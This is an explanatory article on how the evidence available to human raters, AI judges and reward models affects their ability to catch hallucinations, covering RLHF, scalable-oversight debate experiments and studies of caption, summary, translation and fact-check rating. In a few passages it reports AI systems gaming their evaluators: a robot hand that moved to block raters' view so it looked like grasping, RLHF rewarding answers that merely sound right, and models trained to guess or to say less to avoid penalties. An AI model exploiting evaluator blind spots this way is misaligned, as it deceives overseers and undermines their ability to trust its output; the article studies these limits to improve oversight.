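# Oversight when the evaluator can see the evidence the model sees

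## What it means to see the evidence the model sees

Developers need to tell good output from bad, both to measure an AI model and to train it. They rely on an evaluator, which can be a person who rates answers, a second AI model that acts as a judge, or a reward model that has learned to predict people's ratings and is used in place of human raters during training. How well an evaluator judges output depends partly on its skill and partly on the evidence it can see, which varies greatly from task to task.

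When a model describes a photograph of a kitchen and writes that three mugs stand on the counter, a rater with the same photograph can count the mugs. When a model answers a question about a fifteen-page story, a rater who has the question and answer but has not read the story must either read it or judge the answer by how it sounds. A model may also answer a factual question from what it learned in training, or from web pages it opened that the rater never sees. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, but a rater who did not know that could not have told that any one of these dates was wrong.

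Researchers call such an error a hallucination, meaning a statement that the model's evidence, or the facts, do not support. Kalai and colleagues repeat a common distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. In their intrinsic example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Anyone who can read the question can catch that mistake, but checking the birthday requires an outside source. Grounding, the practice of tying each claim in an answer to specific evidence that supports it, is meant to make errors like the wrong birthday just as easy to catch.

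### Missing evidence and missing skill

An evaluator faces an information asymmetry when the model has evidence the evaluator lacks, and a capability gap when the evaluator has the same evidence but less skill or knowledge to interpret it. A radiologist who receives a model's written report without the scan faces an information asymmetry, and sending the scan removes it. A passer-by who receives the scan still faces a capability gap, because they have the same image as the model but little ability to interpret it.

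The difference has practical consequences in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a model towards outputs that people rate highly. People rate sample outputs, a reward model learns to imitate the ratings, and the developer trains the model to score well with the reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) classifies partial observability, where the evaluator sees only part of what happened or of the information the model had, as a tractable problem that better methods could address within RLHF. It classifies people's poor judgement of difficult tasks, which persists even with perfect information and extra time, as fundamental, because a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF.

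Their example of partial observability is a simulated robot hand that had to grasp an object in three dimensions, with raters who saw only flat pictures. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object, which on a flat picture looked the same as reaching for it. Those raters needed no more training. A second camera angle would probably have done. (Lang and colleagues give failures of this kind a formal treatment in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).)

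The gaps overlap in places. Casper and colleagues point out that a rater who has the whole record but too little time to read it is effectively in the position of someone who has only part of it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes an evaluator more abstractly, as a partition of possible cases into groups whose members the evaluator cannot tell apart. Two cases in the same group get the same grade, whether the evaluator lacks the scan that would distinguish them or the training to read it. The limits in this account hold for a capability gap of any size, while other formal accounts predict how oversight worsens as the gap widens.

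Researchers studying scalable oversight have often used an information gap to imitate a capability gap. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not reliably judge unaided. Testing these methods requires a supervisor who is weaker than the model on questions with known answers, and hiding the evidence is an easy way to create one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues have two models argue about a text that both can read, and a blind judge must decide without seeing it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the substitution explicitly: "we engineer the capability gap using information asymmetry".

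Hiding text from a judge is an imperfect substitute for a gap in ability, since a judge who can't see the text may still be a capable reader. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues that superhuman systems will probably differ from people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge in the long run, so experiments should ideally reproduce several of these differences rather than rely on hidden text alone. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had already run debates over hidden texts separately from debates over problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had all the evidence but was a weaker model.

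Definitions of capability can also fail to separate skill from access to evidence. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assigns each participant a capability score and assumes that baseline accuracy, the share of questions the participant gets right at the outset, rises with the score. An excellent reader without the story and a poor reader who has it can therefore get the same score, even though giving them the story would change only the first reader's answers. Sandwiching experiments have a similar ambiguity. In these experiments, non-experts use a model to reach expert-level judgments, which the experimenters then check against experts or known answers. A non-expert may lack skill, evidence, or both.

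### Where a model's evidence can sit

The simplest case is evidence in the prompt, such as a photograph, story or contract that a user pastes in. A developer can show all of it to the rater, and the only obstacle is the time it takes to read.

Evidence may also come from retrieved pages and the output of tools, such as a search engine or a program that the model runs. Whether an evaluator can see this evidence depends a good deal on record-keeping. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary AI judge as a reader of a fixed packet, which contains the answer and whatever context somebody chose to supply. The packet leaves out workspace files, database records, the results of running code and live web pages. A log of an agent's work can look complete and still disagree with the files the agent left behind. The judge can get the missing evidence only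 by rereading the files, querying the database or running the code again, and the survey is about judges that do this. A web page may have changed since the model read it.

What a model learned in training is harder to show a rater, because no single document corresponds to it. The rater can look the fact up elsewhere. You et al. give the example of a drug dosage, which a judge may have to check against current prescribing information because neither the packet nor the judge's own knowledge is enough to verify it. This check establishes whether the claim is true, but not whether the model had any grounds for making it, and often the grounds are thin. Kalai et al. show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a model with only that training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

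The last kind of evidence is the model's internal computation, which includes intermediate results and perhaps signs of doubt that don't appear in its output. A rater can't read these directly, but instruments such as probes can detect some of them. The interpretability company Goodfire trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT with rewards computed from the model's own internal features. When run together with the probes that read those features, the trained model hallucinated 58% less, at about a ninetieth of the cost per intervention of using an AI judge. However, a probe gives the evaluator only an estimate, and someone still has to check on known cases that the estimate is accurate.

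### Informed oversight, and labels that teach guessing

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later helped popularise RLHF, described what he called the informed oversight problem, which is how an overseer can find out everything an AI agent knows about how good its proposed action is. In his example, an overseer wants to train an AI to make original art but cannot tell original art from plagiarism. The agent may know exactly which picture it copied, but the overseer sees only the result and so rewards a good copy as much as a good original.

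*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a wiki entry from the same year, states the problem more exactly. An agent A produces an output y, whose true value is U(y), and an overseer B gives it a reward B(y). Maximising the reward amounts to maximising the true value only if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A has no information that would let it predict B's errors. This condition can fail even when B is smarter than A. Suppose the task is to output squares that belong to a full solution of a Sudoku, and A solves the puzzle but outputs only some of the squares. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of B's solutions will not match A's squares, so B cannot tell whether they belong to a full solution. B could check this trivially if it had the rest of A's grid.

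As a remedy, jessicat considers letting B see A's thought processes along with the output, though this requires some understanding of how A thinks. Christiano later stressed that observation alone may not be enough. In his example, an agent defends a computer network, and an overseer may see every bit that crosses an interface yet have almost no idea whether an attack is under way.

Christiano argued that if an overseer refuses to approve anything it cannot follow, its agent will lose out to agents without that restriction, because some actions work for reasons that are very hard to reconstruct. He also thought that asking the agent for an explanation would not be enough, because what the agent knows may rest on complicated regularities in its training data that no hint would reveal.

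John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described another form of this gap in a 2023 talk on truthfulness. He discussed supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example answers and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. According to The Decoder, Schulman pictured a model's knowledge as a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching the model to read answers off it. Suppose the training set asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the correct answer, "Solo". A model with that fact in its graph learns to report what it knows, but a model without it learns to give a confident title without knowing the answer. Training can also teach a model to withhold something it does know. The people who write the answers cannot avoid either error, because they do not know what the model knows.

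So a skilled labeler who writes only true sentences can still teach a model to make things up. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) sets out this argument at greater length and limits it to knowledge-seeking questions, which the model must answer from memory. When the prompt contains the text the answer should be based on, the labeler can see the model's evidence, and Goldberg thinks imitation works very well.

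For questions from memory, he follows Schulman in preferring reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and loses points for bad ones. He suggests a high score for a correct answer, a middling one for "I don't know" and a heavy penalty for a wrong answer. If these scores are 1, 0 and −3, a model that is right with probability p gains p − 3(1 − p) on average by answering, which beats "I don't know" only when p is above 0.75. This assumes the evaluator recognises every wrong answer. If the evaluator accepts a share q of wrong answers as right, the average gain becomes p + (1 − p)(4q − 3). At q = 0.5, answering is better whenever p exceeds 0.5. At q = 0.75, a guess never loses points on average, so the penalty no longer deters guessing. The Decoder reports that Schulman has a similar worry, that raters do not always have the information to verify a statement and RLHF rewards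 "what's convincing, what sounds right".

Some readers of Goldberg's post were not persuaded. One pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which models with only supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than models that had also gone through RLHF. Another replied that this held only for the largest model. Better evidence came a year later. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model, then tested it on questions without any supporting text. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites further work in which models asked questions they did not know the answers to imitated the answers attached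 to unknown examples in their fine-tuning data. These findings are good support for Schulman's mechanism, but the experiments did not test whether labelers who could see what the model knows would write better labels.

### A shared set of questions and three measures

A fair test of how much evidence helps must ask the same questions with and without it. Many experiments take their questions from QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and each question has four options. *L-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark that reuses some of the questions, includes one about why Syme accepted the mission with Tate. The options are that he needed a way back to Earth, expected a reward, respected Tate, or had no plan for his life. The correct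 answer is that he expected a reward, but all four options sound reasonable to someone who has not read the story.

Pang and colleagues had writers read each text in full before writing questions about it. Other annotators then read the text and answered the questions without a time limit, and their majority vote set the correct answer. For each question, five more people had only 40 seconds with the text and 5 seconds to choose an answer. Most of these timed readers got about half of the questions wrong, and those questions form the hard subset. New readers without a time limit agreed with the majority answers 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% of the time on the hard subset. Untimed annotators took 50 to 60 minutes to read a text and answer its 20 questions, while timed readers answered ten questions in 11 or 12 minutes.

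The best model of 2021 scored 43.3% on this set from the questions and options alone, so a blind judge's baseline is higher than the 25% expected from random choice. It is also unclear how much of a story an evaluator needs. *L-Eval*, which corrected or deleted some faulty questions, reports that extracted paragraphs are enough to answer most of the set's questions. Pang and colleagues found that their models scored at most 78.3% on extracts, even when the correct answer was used to pick the sentences, though stronger models might have scored higher on the same extracts.

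Results are usually reported as accuracy, the share of judgments that are right, which can make a careless evaluator look good. If 20 of 100 claims are false, a rater who marks 20 claims as false and is right about 15 of them has an accuracy of 90%, from catching 15 false claims and accepting 75 true ones. But the rater has also accepted 5 of the 20 false claims, a false positive rate of 25%. This rate is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts as right, called q in the reward calculation. A rater who accepts every claim still has an accuracy of 80%, with a false positive rate of 100%.

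When there is no answer key, researchers compare raters with each other. Suppose two raters each mark 20 of the 100 claims as false, with 15 in common. They agree on those 15 and on the 75 that both accept, so their raw agreement is 90%. But two people who each marked 20 claims at random would agree on 68% on average (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the raters' agreement above chance by the most they could have achieved above chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. A high kappa doesn't guarantee that the raters are right, because two raters who both lack the source may accept the same fluently worded mistake.

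Experiments can use these measures to test the intuition behind the kitchen photograph. The claim is that, given the same questions and equal skill, an evaluator who shares the model's evidence will judge more accurately and with less effort, and will be harder to fool, than one who does not.

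## Checking claims about an image that both can see

A photograph is probably the easiest kind of evidence to share. Most people can understand an everyday scene without training, and a rater can look at it again as often as needed. The rater's main task is to split the answer into claims small enough to be true or false on their own. For each claim, the rater finds the relevant part of the image, decides whether the image supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open, and corrects or deletes the claim if it fails.

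Suppose a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, describes a photograph of a kitchen: "Three white mugs stand on the counter to the left of a kettle. The calendar on the wall is open at March, and someone has just finished breakfast." The photograph shows two white mugs and a blue one to the left of a kettle, and a calendar open at May. No people or food are visible.

| Claim | Where the rater looks | Verdict | Correction |
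|---|---|---|---|
| There are three mugs on the counter | The counter | Supported | None |
| The mugs are white | Each mug in turn | Contradicted | "two white mugs and a blue one" |
| They are to the left of the kettle | The mugs and the kettle | Supported | None |
| The calendar is open at March | The heading on the calendar | Contradicted | "May" |
| Someone has just finished breakfast | The whole picture | Undecidable | Delete |

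The corrected caption reads, "Two white mugs and a blue one stand on the counter to the left of a kettle. The calendar on the wall is open at May." Correcting it took a few glances at the image and no outside source.

Real instructions to raters are stricter about where an error begins and ends. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) told raters to mark only the characters that would have to change to make the answer correct, and to label each marked span as an invention, a mischaracterisation, misread text, a miscount or something else. In the kitchen caption, a rater would mark "white" and "March" rather than the whole claims containing them.

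Instructions differ most over claims that the image can't settle. Mickus and colleagues count a specific fact that the image can't confirm as an error, so "This is a beach in Thailand" is wrong for a picture of an ordinary tropical beach, but "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, gave plausible interpretations a separate label, "analysis", and excluded them when calculating how much of a description was false. The remark about breakfast would be an error under the first scheme and might be analysis under the second, so hallucination rates from the two datasets can't be compared directly.

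### How often raters agree

Mickus and colleagues published their dataset, SHEEP, in August 2026. It has 20,000 answers to questions about images, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Five models produced 18,400 of them. People wrote the other 1,600 with deliberate mistakes, and most of these answers were translated from one of the four languages into the others. Three raters checked each answer with the image in front of them.

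The researchers measured how far raters agreed on whether an answer contained any error, using a version of Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does. With two possible verdicts, this version assumes 50% agreement by chance, so alpha = 1 − 2D, where D is the share of paired verdicts that differ. Alpha was 0.41 for model answers picked at random, 0.46 for model answers that an AI judge had helped to select, and 0.57 for human-written answers, equivalent to raw agreement of 70.5%, 73% and 78.5%.

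These are low figures for people looking at the same picture. The human-written answers should have been easy to check, since the writers had to put in a single type of mistake that a rater could find from the image alone. Some of the disagreement may come from raters missing errors. If two raters each independently notice a given error 80% of the time, they will give the same verdict on it only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), even if they would agree about it once somebody pointed it out. Raters may also disagree about what counts as a hallucination, which Mickus and colleagues think is often subjective. The SHEEP figures don't show how much of the disagreement comes from each cause.

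Raters find it even harder to agree on exactly which words are wrong. In one French example, a model described a black sheep grazing. All three raters marked the sheep as invented, but one highlighted the entire answer, another marked four short spans and the third marked two longer ones. A training method that relies on where an error starts and ends would get a different training signal from each rater.

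*ClaimDiff-RL* (May 2026) uses an AI judge to check a captioning model's claims and trains the model on the results. The judge receives the image, the model's caption and a second caption for comparison. It uses the differences between the captions to choose which points to check, then checks each one against the image. It may find that one caption is right, that both are, or that neither is.

In a separate test of the same kind of claim-level judging, three human experts reviewed about 300 of the judge's labels, on roughly 100 captions, and found 87% correct. But they reviewed only labels the judge had already made, so the result doesn't show how many errors the judge missed. A second experiment suggests that it misses quite a few. The judge saw the images both with and without a human-written caption to check against. With the human-written caption, it found an average of 1.52 hallucinations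 in each caption from one of the trained models. Without it, the judge found an average of 0.97 in captions from the same model for the same images.

Omissions were harder to judge than false statements. When *ClaimDiff-RL* compared two AI judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the correlation between their counts was 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for missing facts. This is probably because a judge checking a false claim knows what to look for in the image, while the caption gives no clue to what it leaves out.

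### One verdict for the answer, or one for each claim

RLHF usually collects preferences between two complete answers rather than feedback on each claim. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) extended this method to images in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. Crowdworkers saw a picture, a conversation and two possible replies. They chose the reply with fewer hallucinations or, if the two tied, the more helpful one. The 10,000 comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each.

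Checking replies against the image works well enough when they are short. If one reply says the motorcycle has a rider and the other says it doesn't, the evaluator can look at the photograph to see which is better. Long replies are harder to compare because their errors can differ in number and severity. Suppose one description of a kitchen gets the number and colour of the mugs wrong, and a second gets both right but adds a cat that isn't there. The second has fewer errors, but many people would consider its error worse. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented or misidentified object three penalty points and any other error one. The first description then scores better, because it loses two points and the second loses three. Two raters could therefore see everything in the picture and agree on every claim,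 but still choose different descriptions because one counts errors and the other weights them by severity.

Length also makes a verdict on a whole answer less informative. If answers contain ten claims each, and each claim has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, 89% of answers will contain at least one error (1 − 0.8¹⁰). When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label the claims in descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, 87.8% of the descriptions contained an error. Labelling nearly every answer "wrong" teaches a model little about which of its claims to change.

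*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) explains the problem for training by writing the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one as Y = Yp + Ys + Yn. Yp is the real improvement, such as the right number of mugs. Ys is a superficial feature that accompanies preferred answers, perhaps a favourite word, and Yn is random variation in phrasing. A preference between two separately generated answers mixes all three. The model has to learn from many examples which part made the answer preferred, and it may learn Ys instead of Yp.

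Yu and colleagues had people correct the model's answer directly. The original and corrected versions then differ only in the words that misdescribed the image, which removes most of the variation in style and phrasing that is unrelated to accuracy. They collected about 1,400 corrected answers, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments each. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%. In training, the corrected words counted five times as much as the unchanged ones.

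The paper's abstract reports a 34.8% reduction in the hallucination rate, but that figure covers only errors about objects. On a test of 146 answers that people checked, the share with an object error fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share with any error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a reduction of about a quarter. The corrections don't account for all of that drop, because fine-tuning on VQAv2, an existing set of short questions and answers about images, lowered the overall rate to 65.1% without them. But that fine-tuning did not reduce object errors, which stood at 34.3% afterwards, so the drop in object errors looks like a real effect of the corrections.

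Yu and colleagues also trained the same model on comparisons from Sun and colleagues instead of corrections. With 200 corrected answers, the model reached about the same hallucination rate as with roughly ten times as many comparisons. The test somewhat favours corrections, because people had corrected the model's own answers, whereas the comparisons were between answers from a different model. Even so, the gap is large and fits the explanation about mixed signals.

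Marking errors without rewriting them takes less work. Gunjal and colleagues did this for 16,000 descriptions of 4,000 photographs, in a dataset called M-HalDetect. Ten raters, who first had to score at least 85% on example tasks, labelled parts of sentences as accurate, inaccurate, analysis or, as a last resort, unsure. Any words a rater left unmarked counted as accurate. This saves time, but it also means that any error a rater overlooks is recorded as accurate.

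The researchers used the labels to train a reward model to judge sentences. A simple version, which only separated inaccurate sentences from the rest, was right 79% of the time, but it gave very high scores to analysis. A reward model that only detects inaccuracies will favour a description full of remarks about the bustle of city life, because few of those remarks can be shown to be false from the photograph. The researchers therefore used a version that treated analysis as a separate class to select the best of 64 descriptions of each picture written by a captioning model, InstructBLIP. In a human evaluation on 50 images, the truthful share of the descriptive text rose from 71% to 87%.

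Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TLDR*, labelled individual tokens. They avoided most of the human labelling by having a language model insert small errors into correct captions, such as four ducks instead of one, so they already knew which words were wrong. A reward model trained on these examples could then highlight suspect words in new captions.

Highlights made human correction faster. Three annotators took an average of 110.7 seconds to fix a caption when the reward model judged only the whole text and 32.8 seconds when it highlighted words, which is the source of the reported threefold speed-up. But the annotators timed themselves and worked on different captions in the two conditions, and Fu and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the corrections. Quality could suffer because the quickest way to use highlights is to check only the highlighted words. An annotator who relied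 entirely on the reward model would repeat its mistakes, and on captions with inserted errors it classified between 87% and 91% of sentences correctly, depending on the underlying model.

There is better evidence that the location of an error is useful in itself. Fu and colleagues asked GPT-4V to revise 25 of its own captions that the detector had flagged. Human judges found that it improved 12 of them when told which words were suspect, and 2 when told only that something in the caption was wrong. It made two captions worse under each condition.

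Claim-level feedback can also reveal when a model becomes more accurate by saying less. *ClaimDiff-RL* trained one captioning model on scores that an AI judge gave to whole captions and another on rewards built up from individual errors. Training on whole-caption scores cut hallucinations quickly, but the captions became much shorter and left out more of the picture. On a public captioning test, the score for reporting the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1 after training with a whole-caption judge that had only the image and the caption, and rose to 49.8 with the best claim-level reward.

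One of the claim-level rewards is 1 − E/(W × D), where D is the number of points of difference the judge finds, E is the total weight of the model's errors, and W is the weight of the most serious kind of error. Errors are weighted 1, 1.25 or 1.6, depending on how serious they are. A caption with five points of difference, one serious error and one minor one scores 1 − 2.6/(1.6 × 5), or 0.675. The second reward, which did best on the captioning test, also takes account of errors in the comparison caption. Changing its weights produced a tradeoff between hallucinations and missing facts that a single score for the caption would have hidden. With equal weights, captions averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts. With heavier penalties for serious errors (1, 1.5 and 2), they averaged 1.32 and 0.92.

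Li and colleagues apply claim-by-claim checking after training, when the model answers a user. Their system splits the answer into claims, gives each a confidence score against the image and deletes those below a threshold. They use 400 images with labelled claims to set a threshold that, for similar images, keeps the chance that the remaining answer exceeds a chosen amount of error below a chosen level. For LLaVA-1.5, this cut the share of faulty answers from 87.8% to 10.0%. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels, which came from GPT-4o, and it ignores omissions, so an empty answer counts as free of error.

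None of these studies hid the picture from human raters to see how much worse they would do. The nearest comparison comes from AI judges that had to work from a description. Sun and colleagues gave a version of GPT-4 that could not process images the names of the objects in each picture and a human-written answer, and it agreed with people 94% of the time about whether replies from two models contained a hallucination. Yu and colleagues tried GPT-4 on the same set of questions and found it unreliable, because the descriptions were incomplete, so they used human raters instead. Gunjal and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 captions and the positions of objects, saw it miss hallucinations and penalise correct statements. A description can stand in for the picture only when it happens to mention the detail in dispute. (Sun and colleagues nonetheless found captions useful as an addition to the image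 for their reward model.)

### Claims and taste

People also rate model-generated images, and here too the rater can see everything. In *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Huang and Wei (2024) had GPT-4V score generated pictures separately on several qualities. One prompt asked for a cartoon giraffe toy in a ballet skirt, dancing by a river at sunset. Whether the giraffe is wearing a skirt is a factual question, and GPT-4V marked one picture down for getting it wrong. It also praised a picture for its thoughtful composition, a judgment that can't be proved right or wrong by looking more closely at the picture.

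When people choose the better of two pictures, they combine both kinds of judgment. Wu and colleagues tested how well various reward models predicted such choices in three collections of human preferences. The best results were 66%, 71% and 83%, where guessing would give 50%. These figures measure agreement between people only indirectly, since a weak reward model would also predict badly. One of the models scored the pictures on looks alone, without using the prompt. In the collection with the 83% result, it still matched 77% of people's choices, more than two models that did use the prompt. Much of what people preferred there evidently had little to do with whether the picture matched the prompt.

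The percentages don't establish that raters agree far more about facts than about beauty. Raw agreement in SHEEP was between 70% and 79%, but judging whether a long answer contains any error is too different from choosing between two pictures for a direct comparison. A clearer difference is that raters can resolve some factual disagreements by checking the image again. If they differ over the number of mugs, they can recount them, and one rater will usually concede. This doesn't work when they prefer different giraffes, and asking more people will only show which giraffe is more popular. Nor does it work for the location of the tropical beach, because the picture doesn't contain that information. Sharing the image makes oversight easier when the image can settle the question, though someone still has to look at the right part of it.

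## Checking text with the source shown, withheld or missing

Raters can check a summary against an article claim by claim, as they would check a caption against a photograph, but reading an article takes longer than looking at a photograph. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), medical experts took about six minutes per fact to compare AI-written conclusions with long research reviews, even with both texts in front of them.

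A rater who sees a summary without the source article can notice clumsy sentences, contradictions and claims that conflict with what they already know. They can't tell whether a plausible sentence came from the article, or whether the summary leaves out something important. When no fixed source exists, as when a model answers from memory, the rater has to search for evidence, choose which pages to trust and decide when to stop looking.

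### Summaries and translations without the original

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, which produced the RoSE dataset, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers score the same news summaries from 1 to 5 with and without the article. The summaries came from 12 systems and covered 100 articles. In one version of the task, crowdworkers saw only the summaries and scored them by preference. In another, they also had the article and judged how well each summary covered the article's important information.

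Showing raters the article hardly changed which systems scored highest. The systems' average scores with and without the article had a correlation of 0.926. Longer summaries scored higher in both versions. Raters agreed with each other less when they had the article, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22, compared with 0.35 without it. Liu and colleagues also looked at four raters who had each scored about 20 examples. A rater's scores with the article had a correlation of 0.404 with the same rater's scores without it, but only 0.188 with other raters' scores with the article.

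Raters may have skimmed the article and gone with their first impression, or the differences between the summaries may have been visible without it. Results from a stricter method suggest that how the researchers posed the question mattered a good deal. They split a human-written summary of each article into small facts, and crowdworkers checked whether each fact appeared in a system's summary. Alpha rose to about 0.75, and the resulting scores, adjusted for length, had almost no correlation with the ratings people gave when they had the article (−0.09). In a follow-up comparison of four systems, GPT-3, which raters liked best with or without the article, scored lowest on this measure.

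The two versions of the task in RoSE weren't quite the same, because one asked raters about preference and the other about coverage. Neither asked raters to look for false statements, so the 0.926 correlation doesn't mean people can spot an invented fact without the article.

A translation study comes closer to changing only the evaluator's access to the source. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Picinini and Castilho, 2025), four professional translators marked errors in machine translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese, first with the Portuguese alone and then, a week later, with the English beside it. For 41 sentences from one system, they marked an average of 24 errors without the English and 29 with it. For another 83 sentences, each translated by two systems, the average stayed at 43 for one system and fell from 15 to 13 for the other when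 the English was shown.

Picinini and Castilho classed 325 of the 333 errors, or 98%, as detectable from the Portuguese alone. Many were easy to notice in context. For example, a travel review about the Great Wall of China used three different Portuguese words for "wall", including the one for the wall of a room. The other eight errors left fluent, sensible Portuguese. One translation turned a "steep" mountain ridge into an "incredible" one. Another dropped a sentence telling eBay customers that they need an account to bid in an auction. Six of the eight were major.

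The translators felt that the work took more time but slightly less effort when they had the English original. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the time required at 6.5 with the original and 3.75 without it, and the effort at 6.5 with it and 7.0 without it.

The 98% figure is probably too optimistic for other settings. All four translators knew English, so they could often guess which English word had produced a strange Portuguese one. When the translation called an online shopper a *hóspede* (a hotel guest), they could tell the original had said "guest". The round without the original also always came first, and individual counts varied a lot. One translator's count for the 41 sentences rose from 6 to 17 when the English was available, while another's count for one of the two competing systems fell from 29 to 13.

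The original text could also matter more as translation systems improve. If a system made a tenth as many visible errors but the same eight hidden ones, the hidden errors would make up about 20% of the total instead of 2%.

Showing the original to a rater who can't read its language helps little, because it only replaces an information asymmetry with a capability gap. Large translation contests have often given such raters a human translation to compare against instead. According to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), rating against the original requires bilingual raters but gives more reliable results.

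### An X-ray report in place of the X-ray

Sometimes the rater has only a description of the evidence. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of labels for 500 chest X-ray studies. The first set came from five radiologists who looked at the images and voted on whether each of 14 conditions was present. The second came from another radiologist, who labelled the same conditions from the summary section of the written report without seeing the images.

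Jain and colleagues compared the labels for the eight most common conditions. Average agreement (kappa) was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how they counted "uncertain" labels. Agreement was highest for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers (0.74) and close to chance for widening of the central part of the chest.

Much of the disagreement had causes other than working from a description, so those numbers are weaker evidence against it than they look. In 223 of the 500 studies, the image labels included the widened chest and the report labels did not. Jain and colleagues attribute this mainly to the labelling rules, under which the radiologist reading reports marked only the most specific condition and left broader ones blank. In another 101 studies, only the image labels included an enlarged heart. Doctors in intensive care often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something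 about it has changed, so in these studies the reports did lack the evidence.

Sometimes the report contained more evidence than the image. In 49 studies, the report labels included fluid in the lungs but the image labels did not. The doctor who wrote the report could often see earlier X-rays and might write that the fluid had "decreased", while the five radiologists had to judge a faint trace in a single image.

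Jain and colleagues then trained a model to predict the image labels from the report text. It matched the image labels better than radiologists who read the reports did. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms, was higher by 0.12 to 0.21 on average. So the reports contained useful clues that the radiologists' labels did not reflect. Some of the gap came from labelling rules and reporting habits, which a model can learn to allow for, and the study can't show how much was due to missing evidence.

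### The same claims with more or less evidence

AI judges make it easy to repeat a check under several conditions. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) asked six AI judges whether each of 1,738 claims was supported, refuted or impossible to settle. The claims came from AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. They stayed the same while the evidence ranged from none to excerpts from up to ten web pages, including the page with the deciding passage.

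The table shows macro-F1, which averages F1 over the three verdicts. Random guessing would score 0.313.

| Evidence given to the judge | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 | Four smaller open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.600 | 0.444 to 0.490 |
| The deciding passage | 0.770 | 0.753 | 0.691 to 0.752 |
| A long extract from the page containing it | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.569 to 0.670 |
| Short excerpts from up to ten pages | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.458 to 0.624 |

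Every judge improved by at least 0.15 when given the deciding passage, and the weaker judges came close to the stronger ones. Most of the gap returned when the judges had to pick out the passage from ten excerpts. The weakest judge scored 0.458 with the excerpts, hardly better than its 0.444 with no evidence. All six judges had the passage they needed, so the obstacle in this condition was skill. A real search would be harder still, because the researchers had already collected the pages and made sure the right passage was included.

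The rest of the model's answer could also mislead a judge that had the deciding passage. LLM-jp-4, one of the open models, labelled 54% of claims as supported when given only the claim and the passage, and 93% when Niwa and colleagues added the original question and the full answer.

Human raters agreed closely once someone had found the relevant passage for them. Three annotators first worked through the collected pages for each claim, at a total cost of about $7.50 per claim. Two new annotators then received 50 of the claims and the passages that had settled them. On 94% of these claims, both of their verdicts matched the original.

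### Searching for evidence

If nobody has collected the source pages, the quality of the check depends on the search. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) splits a long answer into separate facts and has a language model look each one up on Google. It agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76. If those 100 were typical, the crowdworkers were wrong on about a fifth of the facts (0.28 × 0.76).

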